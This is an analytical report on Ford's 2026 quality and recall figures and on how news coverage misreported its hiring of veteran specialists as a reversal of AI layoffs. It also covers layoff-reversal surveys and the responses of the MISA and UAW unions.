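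J.D. Power first added dealers' repair records to the study in 2024, so part of Ford's change in rank since 2023 could come from the new method. This does not affect the 41-point gain from 2025 to 2026, because both years' studies used repair records.

### How Ford's three-year-old cars did

J.D. Power's Vehicle Dependability Study measures how cars hold up after three years. For the 2026 edition, the company asked 33,268 original owners of 2023 models about 184 possible problems. *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026) reports an average of 204 problems per 100 vehicles (PP100), the worst since J.D. Power redesigned the study in 2022.

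Ford scored 228, according to SlashGear's *JD Power Has Named Its Most Dependable Large Light-Duty Pickup For 2026*. That was 24 points worse than the average for three-year-old cars, while Ford's new cars were 23 points better than the average in the IQS. Among Ford's main rivals in pickup trucks, Chevrolet scored 178, Ram 216 and GMC 229.

The two studies measure different things, so the difference between their scores means little. They also cover cars from different periods. Ford had designed most of its 2023 models before it merged its industrial teams or began hiring the technical specialists. It ranked about 15th for initial quality in 2023, and that year's cars were still below average three years later. Their poor dependability score is therefore not evidence against Ford's recent changes.

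Much remains unknown about the 2026 models. They should appear in J.D. Power's dependability study in 2029, and good early results do not guarantee that a transmission will last. J.D. Power also plans to add repair records to the study from 2027. This will make later scores hard to compare with the earlier score of 228, so Ford's distance from the average will be a better guide than its score.

### Recalls in 2026

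Ford had issued 51 recalls by late June 2026, more than twice as many as any competitor, according to Carscoops' article on the IQS result, *Jim Farley Says It Took Ford Four Years*. By 9 November it had issued 85, covering more than 14.2 million vehicles, according to Daily Voice's *Ford Recalls 78K+ Pickup Trucks, Lincoln SUVs* (2026).

| | Recalls | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 153 | 12.9 million |
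| 2026 to 9 November | 85 | 14.2 million |

At that pace, Ford would finish 2026 with about 99 recalls, 35% fewer than in 2025 but still far above any carmaker's annual total before 2025. Ford has already recalled more vehicles in 2026 than in all of 2025.

On Ford's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) on 28 July, Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, told analysts that Ford had recalled about 12 million vehicles but that the number of recalls was down about 40%. (A Carscoops headline that month, *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (2026), gave a higher total.) Both the drop in the number of recalls and the surge in 2025 are weak evidence about the quality of Ford's cars, because Ford had to reopen old recalls under its consent order with the regulator. Once it has dealt with most of them, the count should fall whatever the quality of its new vehicles.

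One recall accounts for almost a third of Ford's recalled vehicles in 2026. In February, Ford recalled nearly 4.4 million vehicles, including F-Series pickups and SUVs, because a software fault could cut communication between the vehicle and a trailer. The trailer's brakes and lights could then stop working (Bloomberg Law, *Ford Recalls 4.4 Million Vehicles on Trailer Controller Flaw*, 2026). One error can affect so many vehicles because carmakers use the same software in several models.

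Other recalls concerned much older cars. According to *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right* (Hughes, 2026), in June Ford recalled more than 387,000 vehicles built between 2012 and 2020 for a second time because its earlier repairs had not worked. This recall reflects badly on Ford's repairs but not on the cars it was building in 2026.

The recalls that bear most on Ford's present quality are those of its newest models. Ford filed three in October, covering 78,740 vehicles from the 2025 to 2027 model years, and Daily Voice described the faults:

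- In 36,994 Lincoln Navigators, the front passenger seat can move by itself. Passengers in the second row can adjust it from a touchscreen, and residue on the screen can set it off.
- On 30,123 pickups, a cable that supports the tailgate can break under a heavy load. A broken manufacturing tool had left some cables badly secured.
- In 11,623 Lincoln hybrids, an anti-rust oil can damage the coating on a circuit board in the transmission. The board may then corrode and the car may shift into neutral while moving.

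A design review should catch faults like those in the seat and the circuit board. An engineer might have asked what happens when the touchscreen is dirty, or whether the oil would damage the coating. The recalls show that vehicles built after most of Ford's changes still had serious faults. However, Ford may have settled the seat and circuit board designs before a specialist could review them, so the recalls do not prove that the reviews failed.

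They also fit Ford's account of finding faults sooner. Ford discovered the tailgate problem in June during testing at its Kentucky Truck Plant, and it had received only 15 American warranty claims for the hybrid fault by late September. No one had reported a crash or injury from any of the three.

Galhotra said on the July call that Ford was seeing "substantial improvements" in the number and size of recalls for newer model years, but gave no figures. A fair comparison has to use cars of the same age. Ford told investors in 2025 that recalls peak when vehicles are three to five years old, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A 2026 model will therefore look better than a 2022 model for some time, even if it is no better made.

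### Warranty costs in 2026

Ford has not published a separate figure for its warranty savings in 2026. It aims to cut $1 billion in costs that year, but the target combines warranty with materials, such as parts from suppliers. Cheaper parts could account for most of the savings. Sherry House, the chief financial officer, told analysts in July that both warranty and material costs were falling and that Ford was on track to meet the target.

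House said the warranty savings were coming from "coverages", meaning ordinary repairs under guarantee, and linked them directly to initial quality. She added, "our recall financials will also follow suit shortly", which suggests that recall costs had not yet improved much. A month earlier, Jim Farley, the chief executive, had told Yahoo Finance that "recall costs are going down", according to Carscoops. He may have been comparing different periods or referring to the cost per recall. On the July call, Farley stressed that software and powertrain recalls are very different. A software update usually costs much less than replacing an engine part.

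The savings in 2025 were also uneven. Fintool reported that warranty costs were about $450 million lower in the third quarter than a year earlier. Ford said they fell by about $500 million over the whole year. If both figures use the same definition, the other three quarters together contributed only about $50 million.

Ford released its latest results, for the third quarter of 2026, in late October. In *Ford Earnings*, the Morningstar analyst Whiston (2026) judged that Ford was "doing a good job" on material and warranty costs but gave no figure for either. Adjusted operating profit rose by 2.8%, but other factors affected it, including higher commodity costs and higher prices for Ford's vehicles, so the increase doesn't show how much Ford saved on repairs.

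Lower spending on ordinary repairs would support the IQS result, since it would mean customers were bringing in fewer faulty cars or the faults were cheaper to fix. For now, the evidence is mainly Ford's own statements. Its annual report for 2026 should give a fuller breakdown.

### What Ford changed after 2023

Ford traces its better score to a reorganisation in 2023. According to its press release, the pandemic had disrupted work in its offices and factories just as vehicles were becoming more dependent on software, and its traditional processes could not cope. Ford responded by merging its industrial departments under Galhotra. In 2026 it added the digital and design teams and renamed the organisation Product Creation and Industrialization.

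A merger like this can affect quality because many faults involve more than one department. Suppose an engineer puts a connector where workers can hardly reach it. Plant staff find loose connectors and ask for a change, but the engineers have a deadline and the buyers have already signed a contract for the part. A single chief can decide which department has to give way, while under three separate chiefs the problem may go unsolved for months.

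Ford also sent teams to suppliers' factories to deal with risks on the spot. It says that involving suppliers earlier cut "launch issues" by 30% in a year, but it does not define the term. In the plants, managers now spend more time on the production floor, and workers suggest more than eight ideas for each improvement project. Bryce Currie, the chief manufacturing officer, wants every plant to be clean enough to eat off the floor so that anything out of place is easy to see. Five plants had met this standard by June.

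The table lists the main changes, the part of the IQS score each could affect, and how soon. The effects and timing are inferences from how each change works, because Ford has not published such a breakdown.

| Change | Where it could show in the score | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Merged organisation and new senior leaders | Any category | Gradually |
| Technical specialists' design reviews | Mainly hardware, such as the powertrain | Years for a new model, months for a revised part |
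| Earlier work with suppliers | Faulty parts, noises and poor fit | Months for current parts, longer for new ones |
| Plant changes and AI vision systems | Loose connections and badly fitted trim | Days or weeks |
| Automated software tests | Infotainment and driving assistance | With the next software release |
| Wireless software updates | Infotainment and driving assistance | Almost at once, even on cars already sold |

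### Why the gain in infotainment matters

Infotainment improved more than any other category at Ford. Across the industry, it was the only category that got worse, largely because of trouble connecting phones through Android Auto and Apple CarPlay.

Ford's press release puts its infotainment score 12.2 points ahead of the industry average, while the website version gives 11. The two figures may use different averages. J.D. Power reported 44.4 infotainment problems per 100 vehicles for mass-market brands and 38.3 for premium ones, so the average for all brands would be about 43. If Ford's score were around 32, it would be 12.2 points ahead of the mass-market average and about 11 ahead of the overall one.

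Infotainment accounts for about half of Ford's lead over other brands in 2026. Ford was 23 points better than the average for all brands, and 11 of those points came from infotainment. It was 25 points better than mass-market brands, and 12.2 of those points came from infotainment. Ford has not broken down its 41-point gain since 2025 by category, so these figures don't show how much of that gain came from infotainment.

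Better software is the most likely reason for that part of the lead, and Ford attributes the infotainment gain to software improvements on its website. Much of the gain may come from the large set of automated tests that Ford runs before releasing code. If so, automation helped produce the result that many news reports presented as a victory of experienced people over AI. The specialists could still have contributed, because some may work on electronics and an expert can suggest which situations to test.

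Wireless updates probably helped too, but they don't always make a car better. In the dependability study, 40% of owners across all brands received a software update in the past year. Only 27% of them said it had improved the vehicle, while 58% noticed no difference.

Ford also reported a significant improvement in powertrains, where it is easier to see how the specialists could have helped. But longer tests, daily engine teardowns and better supplier parts could all have had the same effect.

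### Whether the specialists caused the improvement

Ford's executives gave different explanations for the turnaround. Galhotra put the specialists "at the heart" of it, while Farley told Yahoo Finance that Ford had "completely transformed all of our plants and our quality operating system".

The timing gives some reason to doubt that design reviews were the main cause. The Super Duty ranked highest in its segment in both 2025 and 2026, but Ford had settled most of its design by 2022, before it began adding the specialists. They could only have improved individual parts later. Models also tend to improve after their first year of production, as engineers and workers fix early faults.

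Ford's score was still slightly worse than average in 2025, about two years after the reorganisation and the start of the hiring. It then improved by 41 points in one year. Design reviews would normally produce a more gradual improvement, as each new model reached the market. Software changes can reach many models at once, so they fit a sudden improvement better. However, the specialists also work on existing problems, and several years of small repairs to parts and processes could have taken effect at about the same time.

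Porsche gained 50 points in the same year and Genesis gained 32, both without Ford's programme, so large gains can have other causes. These include changes in which models a brand sells and how easy their controls are to use.

None of this shows that the specialists had little effect. Neither Ford nor J.D. Power has separated their contribution from that of Ford's other changes, and no one else can do so from the published scores. Ford made the changes over the same few years and in the same organisation, so there is no comparable group of Ford vehicles made with all the other changes but without the specialists.

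Ford could get closer to an answer if its records show which parts the specialists reviewed, when, and what they changed. It could then compare how often owners reported problems with those parts and with similar parts that weren't reviewed. Suppose problems fell from 20 to 12 per 100 vehicles for the reviewed parts, and from 20 to 16 for the others. The reviews might account for the additional drop of 4 problems per 100 vehicles.

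Even this comparison could mislead, because managers would probably send the most troublesome parts to the specialists first, and those parts have the most room to improve anyway. Ford could reduce this bias by comparing areas by when their specialists joined. It added them over three years, so some technologies must have had an expert well before others. The evidence that specialists reduced problems would be much stronger if problems fell first where specialists arrived first, and those areas had not also received new tests or suppliers.

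A simpler record would also help. For each serious fault found in a design review, Ford could note who found it, whether its automated checks had already passed the design, and what the fault would probably have cost if it had reached customers.

The next few years should provide a harder test of Ford's quality. Farley told analysts in July that Ford was entering a heavy period of new launches, including all-new F-Series and Super Duty trucks. The specialists can review these trucks while engineers are still designing them, and Ford will not have had years of production to correct early faults.

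## How the hiring came to be reported as a reversal of AI layoffs

Ford's executives admitted in June 2026 that the company had expected too much of AI, but they did not say that it had dismissed anyone to replace them with AI. News outlets added that claim. The OECD's incident monitor lists a Gadget Review article headlined "Ford Fired Its Best Engineers, Let AI Take Over, Then Brought Them Back", which it dates to 25 June, the day Bloomberg's report came out. Over the next two weeks the claim spread to better-known outlets, several of which cited Bloomberg.

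### From "rehired" to "fired"

Bloomberg's headline was "Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors After AI Fell Short". Readers could easily infer that all these people had once worked at Ford and that AI had been doing their jobs in the meantime. But the article counted recruits from suppliers among the 350 and did not say that AI had taken anyone's job.

Other early reports had the same mismatch between headline and text. The text of The Verge's *Ford had to hire back former engineers to fix mistakes* makes clear that only some of the hires were former engineers. The Next Web's *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) says that Ford had "rehired, newly hired, or promoted" them. Retail Gazette's *Ford rehires veteran engineers as AI quality systems disappoint* (2026) says in its first sentence that Ford rehired 350 engineers, but its second sentence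 includes recruits from suppliers in that number.

Later headlines recast the engineers' departure as a replacement or a layoff. Examples are Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, Fox 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* and Bradley's article for the technology site BGR. The table compares seven outlets. The BBC's row relies on AfroTech's summary of the BBC report.

| Date | Outlet | What it added | What it left out | Source it gave |
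|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Bloomberg | "Quality inspectors", in the headline | Promotions | Ford's press call |
| 25 June | The Verge | Errors by "the company's robots" | New recruits, in the headline | Ford |
| 26 June | The Next Web (Stan) | AI systems "meant to replace" the veterans | New hires and promotions, in the headline | The Verge |
| By 29 June | BBC | 900 AI cameras | New recruits and promotions | Ford's executives, including on a 2025 earnings call |
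| Undated | Tom's Guide | AI "replaced hundreds of engineers" | Recruits from suppliers | Bloomberg |
| 1 July | Fox 2 Detroit | "AI layoffs" | Who lost their jobs, and when | The Verge, Bloomberg, Ford, Fox Business |
| 6 July | BGR (Bradley) | Ford "fired many of its engineers" | Promotions | Bloomberg and the 2025 earnings call |

The last three gave no evidence of the dismissals. Fox 2 Detroit's headline refers to "reported layoffs" without saying who reported them, and Fox Business, one of its four sources, does not mention layoffs. The phrase "AI layoffs" comes from the title and description of a television interview with an executive from another company. Fox 2 Detroit also printed both versions of Charles Poon's admission, The Verge's with "adjusting" and Bloomberg's with "ingesting", without noting the difference.

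Bradley's claim that Ford "fired" engineers appears in the page's description, the short text that search engines and social media often show with a link. The article itself is slightly milder, saying that Ford "attempted to replace" some engineers with AI, but it also recasts the engineers as quality inspectors, as Bloomberg's headline did.

Some outlets attributed the claim to Ford itself. On 26 June the technology site Neowin ran the headline "Ford execs say they made a mistake when they replaced human engineers with AI". The headline presented Poon's admission about what Ford had expected from the tools as an admission about staffing.

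The number 350 also changed meaning. Bloomberg reported that Ford had hired 350 engineers. *Ford заменил 350 инженеров на ИИ, но вскоре снова нанял их* (2026), from the Russian-language edition of the Ukrainian car site Auto24, says in its headline that Ford replaced 350 engineers with AI and "soon" hired them again, although its opening sentence says only that Ford had planned to replace them. *Ford Rehires 300 Veteran Engineers Replaced By AI* (Hill, 2026) also describes the engineers as rehired after being replaced by AI, but uses Ford's lower figure of 300. It appeared on 6 July, four days after Ford had said that some of the specialists were internal promotions.

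Al Bawaba's *Ford re-hires fired engineers after AI fails to meet expectations* (2026) also claimed that Ford decided to fire its top safety and quality engineers because it wanted to cut costs and had "bought into the AI buzz". No Ford executive had said anything like this on the press call.

### The cameras and the order of events

The BBC, Tom's Guide and Bradley all used Kumar Galhotra's remarks on an October 2025 earnings call that Ford was "deploying AI across the entire industrial system", including 900 AI cameras in its plants. Bradley presented this as a rushed move to AI that damaged quality and led Ford to hire the 350 specialists.

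Events could not have happened in that order, because Ford had begun adding specialists about two years before the earnings call. Putting Galhotra's remark about cameras next to Poon's about design also made it look as if the cameras had failed. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* stated outright that the cameras "missed defects that experienced engineers caught", which Ford has not said.

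Ground News' *Ford Rehires Engineers After A.I. Backfires* distorted the timeline even more. According to its summary, Ford hired all 350 engineers on a single day, 28 June 2026. Ground News groups articles on the same event, and it counted 113 on this one.

The HR trade press kept the three-year timeline but presented the case as a general lesson. In *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces*, Sellers (2026) wrote that experienced engineers had left before Ford captured their knowledge, and in the next sentence that Ford has over 5,000 fewer workers than in 2020. Sellers did not claim that AI caused the reduction, though many readers probably assumed it did.

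### What Fortune and Motor1 changed

At least two outlets revised their articles after hearing from Ford. Rogelberg's article in *Fortune* ends with a note that it includes "additional context from a Ford representative". The article describes the engineers as hired, not rehired.

Motor1 changed both its headline and its article. On 2 July Rosenholtz added Ford's statement about promotions and "new talent" at the top, but left much of the older text below. The summary still says Ford rehired 350 engineers, and a later paragraph still suggests that some may have lost their jobs to AI, so the article now gives two incompatible accounts.

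Neither outlet called its change a correction. In its statements to them, Ford did not directly deny that it had replaced people with AI, though it could have done so in one sentence. Ford mentioned promotions, but this corrects the story only for readers who realize that promoted employees already worked there and so were not rehired.

### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD's monitor collects news articles about AI. Software groups articles on the same event, writes a summary and labels an article an "AI incident" if it describes harm that AI has already caused. The software can label an article "complementary information" if it only reports a company's response or gives an update.

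The monitor's summary of the Ford case begins by stating that Ford "replaced experienced engineers with AI-driven quality control and diagnostic systems". It classifies the case as an incident and lists physical injury among the types of harm. Beneath the summary are 11 articles, each with its own machine-written assessment:

| Label | Articles |
|---|---|
| AI incident (7) | Inc., Breitbart, Gadget Review, Bloomberg Law, CNBC-TV18, AutoSpies, Neowin |
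| Complementary information (4) | Bloomberg, Business Insider, The Verge, Internewscast Journal |

The articles closest to Ford's account mostly fall into the second group. According to the note on Bloomberg's article, the AI's shortcomings "did not directly or indirectly cause any harm". The note on Business Insider's article describes the AI as part of a successful effort to improve quality. Bloomberg Law's article appears to be another edition of the same Bloomberg report, but the software labelled it an incident because of financial and operational harm to Ford.

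The most serious parts of the summary probably come from Gadget Review. Among the 11 notes, only the one on its article mentions 94 recalls or any deaths. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the fatal crashes, which involved BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. BlueCruise helps control a car on the road and has no role in designing it or inspecting it at the plant, so the crashes are not evidence about the tools that Poon and Galhotra discussed.

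The summary combines two different kinds of AI and includes the claim that Ford replaced its engineers. Anyone using the monitor to count harmful AI incidents will find Ford's quality programme listed as one that injured people.

### Three tests for an AI-layoff reversal

An AI-layoff reversal occurs when an employer cuts jobs, gives AI as the reason, and then restores the jobs because AI fell short. This definition relies on the employer's stated reason for the cuts because outsiders can rarely establish the real one. It will therefore miss employers that don't mention AI and include some that blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

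Ford cut thousands of salaried jobs between 2019 and 2023, but it gave reasons other than AI. Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) reported that Ford was making the June 2023 cuts as it tried to close a $7 billion cost gap with its competitors and moved to electric vehicles. Jim Farley had said that much of the workforce lacked the right skills for that move. The evidence is mixed on whether hiring the specialists reversed the cuts. AI's shortcomings were one reason for adding them, but Ford has not shown that they filled the jobs it had cut.

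Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a clearer case. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting human agents again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports that Klarna's workforce fell by 2,100, from 5,500 to 3,400. That figure covers the whole company, which shrank largely by not replacing people who left, and many of its customer-service agents were employed by outside contractors. Klarna did reverse its policy on human service, but the new recruitment began as a small trial and did not restore anything close to 2,100 jobs.

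Commonwealth Bank of Australia fits the definition best. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while the Finance Sector Union said that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering staff overtime. In August the bank apologised and let the workers keep their jobs, saying that it had not considered all the relevant business factors and that the roles were not redundant. The bank thus admitted that it had misjudged how much work remained for people, but it did not say that the bot had malfunctioned.

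| Test | Ford | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut jobs | Yes, in several rounds | Yes, largely by not replacing leavers | Yes, announced 45 cuts |
| Gave AI as the reason | No, it cited costs, strategy and skills | Yes | Yes |
| Restored them because AI fell short | Partly, and not clearly the same jobs | Partly, on a small scale | Yes, within about a month |

### What the popular story gets right

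The popular story has a reasonable basis, even though Ford's job cuts don't count as AI layoffs when judged by motive. Ford cut experienced staff, came to rely more on automation and admitted that its expectations of AI were mistaken. Galhotra said that Ford had "brought back" technical specialists, so reporters had some reason to write that it had rehired them.

A company can also replace people with software without laying anyone off. If ten engineers retire and a manager fills only four of the posts because a new AI tool is supposed to do the rest of the work, AI has replaced six engineers. Ford may have done something like this. Poon's account that veterans left before the tools could learn from them would fit, but he didn't say that Ford had left their posts empty.

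A report could therefore fairly say that Ford expected AI to make up for experience the company had lost or neglected. Sellers came close to saying this when describing a belief that automated systems "could substitute for the institutional knowledge" of veteran engineers. The claim that Ford fired people so that AI could do their jobs goes further.

### How common such reversals are

Tom's Guide presented Ford as one of several companies that had changed course, and cited a Careerminds survey of 600 personnel managers who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. The survey ran from 12 to 14 February 2026, according to Innovative Human Capital. More than three-quarters of the managers said that their organisation had cut jobs because of "technological advancements like AI", which could include ordinary software.

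Among companies with such layoffs, 32.7% had since refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half, which together is about two-thirds. But Careerminds confused roles with people, much as the Ford coverage did. Its figures are for refilled roles, which can go to new people, yet it wrote in a heading that most organisations "rehire laid-off employees". Gadget Review's *The AI Boomerang* repeated this as two-thirds of companies rehiring "some of those same employees".

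Other headlines also made the results more dramatic. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) presented answers to a question about doing things differently as regret. The nine in ten combines the 41.2% of managers who would definitely have approached the layoffs differently with the 50.3% who would have made selective changes, such as cutting other roles. In the same survey, 87.5% said automation had successfully replaced at least some of the roles, and only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved.

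Careerminds claimed in a heading that 75% of organisations found AI redundancies "cost more than they saved", but its own figures show that 30.9% found this and another 42.4% broke even.

Careerminds has a commercial reason to emphasise regret, though this doesn't make the answers false. It sells outplacement, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, and a planning tool called Workforce Intelligence, which it recommends at the end of its report as a way to avoid these mistakes.

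Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found that 32% of organisations with AI-linked layoffs later had to rehire, according to CareerMetrics' *AI Layoffs Are Backfiring*. That is less than half of Careerminds' two-thirds, even though Careerminds' figure leaves out companies that refilled fewer than a quarter of the roles. Differences in question wording and choice of respondents probably explain much of the gap.

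The research firms Forrester and Gartner are often cited too, mainly for forecasts. Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted AI-attributed layoffs and predicted that half of such layoffs would be "quietly reversed", according to Recruiting News Network. Gartner expected half of the companies that blamed AI for cuts to rehire for similar work by 2027. Neither forecast is a count of actual reversals. Gartner also surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reported in *Fortune* that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but that the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. This finding concerns the financial results of the cuts and is little evidence of how many companies reversed them.

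Employment records are better evidence than managers' opinions. The analytics firm Visier examined data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that employers had rehired 5.3% of the people they laid off, according to Can Robots Take My Job, an anonymous website. The rate had been stable since 2018 but had recently begun to rise. It covers all layoffs, so the rise could have causes other than AI.

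The 5.3% and the Careerminds figure could both be right, because the first counts people and the second counts companies. Most companies could be refilling some roles while few laid-off workers get their jobs back. Suppose every company in the Careerminds survey had cut the same number of jobs and refilled as few as its answer allows. Together they would have refilled about 26% of the jobs. If one in five of those went to someone the company had laid off, about 5% of the laid-off workers would have returned.

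Employers also attribute fairly few layoffs to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted about 55,000 in the United States in 2025, or 4.5% of the total, according to Gadget Review. Even if employers reversed half of them, as Forrester predicted, that would be roughly 27,500 jobs.

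## How unions and workers' representatives responded

Few labour bodies responded publicly to Ford's hiring of the specialists. The fullest response came from the Motor Industry Staff Association (MISA), a South African union for people who sell, service and repair cars. The United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents Ford's factory workers in the United States, warned about AI eight days before Ford's press call but seems not to have commented on the hiring.

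### MISA's statement

The union MISA argued in *Ford’s AI setback proves human expertise is irreplaceable* that the hiring supported its view that AI cannot replace human judgement, tacit knowledge and lived experience. Patel (2026) reported the statement in *Let down by AI*, published in the South African newspaper *The Citizen* on 7 July.

Martlé Keyter, MISA's chief executive officer for operations, said that AI could assist people but "cannot replace the human innovation and intervention that drives progress". She added that technology must never take away the dignity of work, and that protecting workers would safeguard both their jobs and the industry.

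MISA asked employers, policymakers and other unions to ensure that AI strengthens the role of workers. It did not propose a particular measure or ask anything of Ford. The union had been more specific before the Ford news. When the South African government invited comments by 10 June 2026 on a draft AI policy, MISA said it would press for retraining funds, seats for workers on AI ethics boards, and guidelines to prevent unfair labour practices.

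In another earlier statement, *Artificial intelligence must not destroy local jobs*, MISA agreed with Deputy President Paul Mashatile that workers needed retraining. Mashatile had asked South Africa's union federations to draw up a charter that would include human oversight of all automated systems. The Ford story therefore gave MISA a new example for a campaign it was already running.

### Whom MISA represents, and Ford's job cuts in South Africa

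MISA has more than 79,000 members, according to its membership page, *Join 79 000+ Members*. They work in what South Africans call the retail motor industry, which includes dealerships, repair shops and fuel stations. In August 2026, MISA (2026) complained that the government's plan for the car industry left this sector out and protected "only those who build cars".

In South Africa, Ford assembles the Ranger pickup at Silverton, in Pretoria, and makes engines at Struandale, in Gqeberha. In August 2025 it told unions that it planned to cut 474 jobs, according to BusinessTech's *Major carmaker cutting back operations in South Africa* (2025). The planned cuts included 391 operators at Silverton, 73 positions at Struandale and 10 administrative jobs. The figures came from the union Solidarity because Ford did not announce a number at first, as Engineering News' *Ford SA to slash jobs* reported.

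Solidarity represented many of the workers affected by the job cuts. The metalworkers' union NUMSA also opposed the cuts and called on Ford to halt them (Nozulela, 2025, *Numsa calls for Ford to halt plan to cut 474 jobs*). MISA mentioned the cuts in its statement on Ford's AI, but most of those who lost their jobs did factory work, which is outside MISA's usual field.

Ford made the cuts because it was selling fewer pickups. In April 2025 the United Kingdom began taxing many double-cab pickups as passenger cars instead of commercial vans, which made them more expensive to own. European orders for the Ranger fell, and a plug-in hybrid version sold less well than Ford had hoped. Neale Hill, president of Ford Motor Company Africa, said the company had to go from three shifts to two. He expected the plant to build about 100,000 vehicles that year, half its capacity.

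### Testing MISA's argument

MISA's statement contains an argument that can be set out in five steps:

1. Ford used AI to catch defects, and the AI did not catch them reliably.
2. Ford therefore had to rehire more than 300 quality inspectors and engineers.
3. The AI failed because it lacked the instinct and understanding of context that experienced people have.
4. AI cannot replace these human abilities in any industry.
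5. Employers, governments and unions should therefore keep workers at the centre of any change that AI brings.

MISA's account of events in the first two steps repeats the press coverage's errors about the cameras, the specialists' occupation and the rehiring. MISA also wrote that Ford had "thousands" of AI cameras, whereas Ford told Rogelberg it had more than 1,000.

MISA's explanation of the failure is closer to that of Charles Poon, who did blame the tools' results on missing experience. But Poon's remedy was to have experienced engineers train the tools, which makes sense only if the tools can learn at least part of what those engineers know. The failure of some AI tools at one company over a few years does not show that AI will never do the work.

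MISA's own members do different jobs from Ford's engineers, so its view of Ford may not apply to them even if it is right. MISA named three uses of AI in the motor trade: predicting when a car will need maintenance, diagnosing faults and serving customers online. Diagnosis is the most similar to the specialists' work, because an experienced mechanic may recognise a failing part by a sound that is hard to describe.

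A diagnostic tool can learn from results much sooner than a design tool can. If the software suggests replacing a fuel pump, the mechanic fits a new one and knows within the hour whether the advice was right. AI could therefore do well at diagnosis in a repair shop even if it does badly at reviewing new designs, though someone would still have to do the repairs.

For union members who answer customers' calls, the job cuts that Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew are a better comparison than Ford's hiring, because the bank's voice bot was meant to do the same kind of work.

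A more modest version of MISA's argument is easier to defend. Ford expected too much of AI and discovered the value of its veterans' knowledge after many had left. A dealership could make the same mistake, whatever AI may eventually do, so employers have good reason to consult experienced staff before cutting their jobs. This narrower argument also fits better with the union's request for retraining funds, which would hardly be necessary if AI could not replace anyone.

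The South African job cuts do little to show that sidelining human expertise is risky. MISA, which drew that lesson from the contrast with Ford's hiring in the United States, conceded that the cuts were "not directly tied to automation". The operators lost their jobs because Ford needed fewer pickups, not because machines took over their work. There is also no public sign that quality suffered. Silverton had won a Ford award for plant quality by August 2026, according to Bizcommunity's *Ford names Angela Weathers Silverton plant manager*, but this is weak evidence because the award may cover work done before the cuts and Ford was judging its own plant.

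Cost was also the issue in January 2026, when Motus, South Africa's largest group of car dealerships, cut 67 jobs in a move that affected MISA members. MISA accused the company of trying to reduce its wage bill while the car market was growing strongly, and did not mention AI. The Ford case would do little to help workers in a dispute like that, because the employer was not claiming that software could do their jobs.

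### The UAW's position in June 2026

Shawn Fain, the UAW's president, spoke about AI at the union's convention in Detroit on 16 June 2026. He called AI and humanoid robots a "profound threat" and told members they were "in a fight for humanity", according to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*.

Fain's main complaint was about who benefits from automation. He said workers were producing far more than before, but their wages had not risen to match. He compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, which in the union's view destroyed millions of jobs after politicians had promised shared prosperity. He also urged the union to resist companies that use automation to make fewer people work harder and longer, often for less money.

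A demand to share the gains differs from a demand to keep human inspectors. Suppose ten inspectors each work 40 hours a week, and new cameras let them do the same work in 20% less time. The plant then needs 320 hours of inspection a week instead of 400. It could keep eight inspectors on 40 hours and save two wages, or keep all ten on 32 hours at the same weekly pay, giving the workers the whole gain as free time. Fain has pressed for a 32-hour week for some time, and raised it again at a union event on AI in Washington in April, as Axios reported in *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

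Fain's case does not depend on AI failing, because there is more to share if the cameras work well. MISA's argument is strongest when they work badly. The news from Ford a week later had little effect on Fain's argument.

The union has not yet turned its concerns into a detailed proposal. The Miami Herald reported that Fain made no specific bargaining demands in the speech, though it expected AI protections to be central to the union's next talks with Ford, General Motors and Stellantis in 2028. The UAW's summary of the day reported votes to raise strike pay to $550 a week and to spend $100 million on organising and bargaining, but did not mention AI. Fain will probably lead the 2028 talks, as he won a second four-year term in October with 68% of the vote, according to Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026).

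Rogelberg's article in *Fortune* contains no comment from the union on the hiring. It puts Fain's speech next to the news about the specialists, so readers could mistake the speech for a response.

The union has likely been silent partly because most of the specialists are probably not members. Ford's engineers in the United States are generally salaried, while the UAW's national contract with the company covers hourly workers. The union has a department for technical, office and professional staff, so some specialists could be members. The inspectors Ford added at Kentucky Truck Plant are much more likely to be members, because the UAW represents the hourly workforce there.

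### Farley's forecasts about jobs

Boing Boing's *Ford rehires hundreds of "graybeard" engineers after AI shortcomings* opened with a 2025 forecast by Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, that AI would replace half of white-collar workers in the United States. It then reported the hiring as if that disproved his forecast.

The forecast and the hiring are compatible. Farley was talking about tens of millions of workers, and in the remark Rosenholtz quotes, he did not say when AI would replace them. A company can expect to need fewer office workers overall and still want more experts in brakes or electronics, as Ford did in 2023. But the hiring is slight evidence against the forecast, because Ford tried AI on one kind of white-collar work and found it less capable than managers had assumed.

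Farley has also said repeatedly that the United States has too few skilled manual workers. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2025, he called factory employees, construction workers and heating and cooling installers "the backbone of our society" (Mathews, 2025, *Ford CEO says new technologies like AI are leaving many workers behind*). That month he put the shortage at 600,000 factory workers and 500,000 construction workers, and wrote that the country would need 400,000 car technicians over the next three years, Fortune reported.

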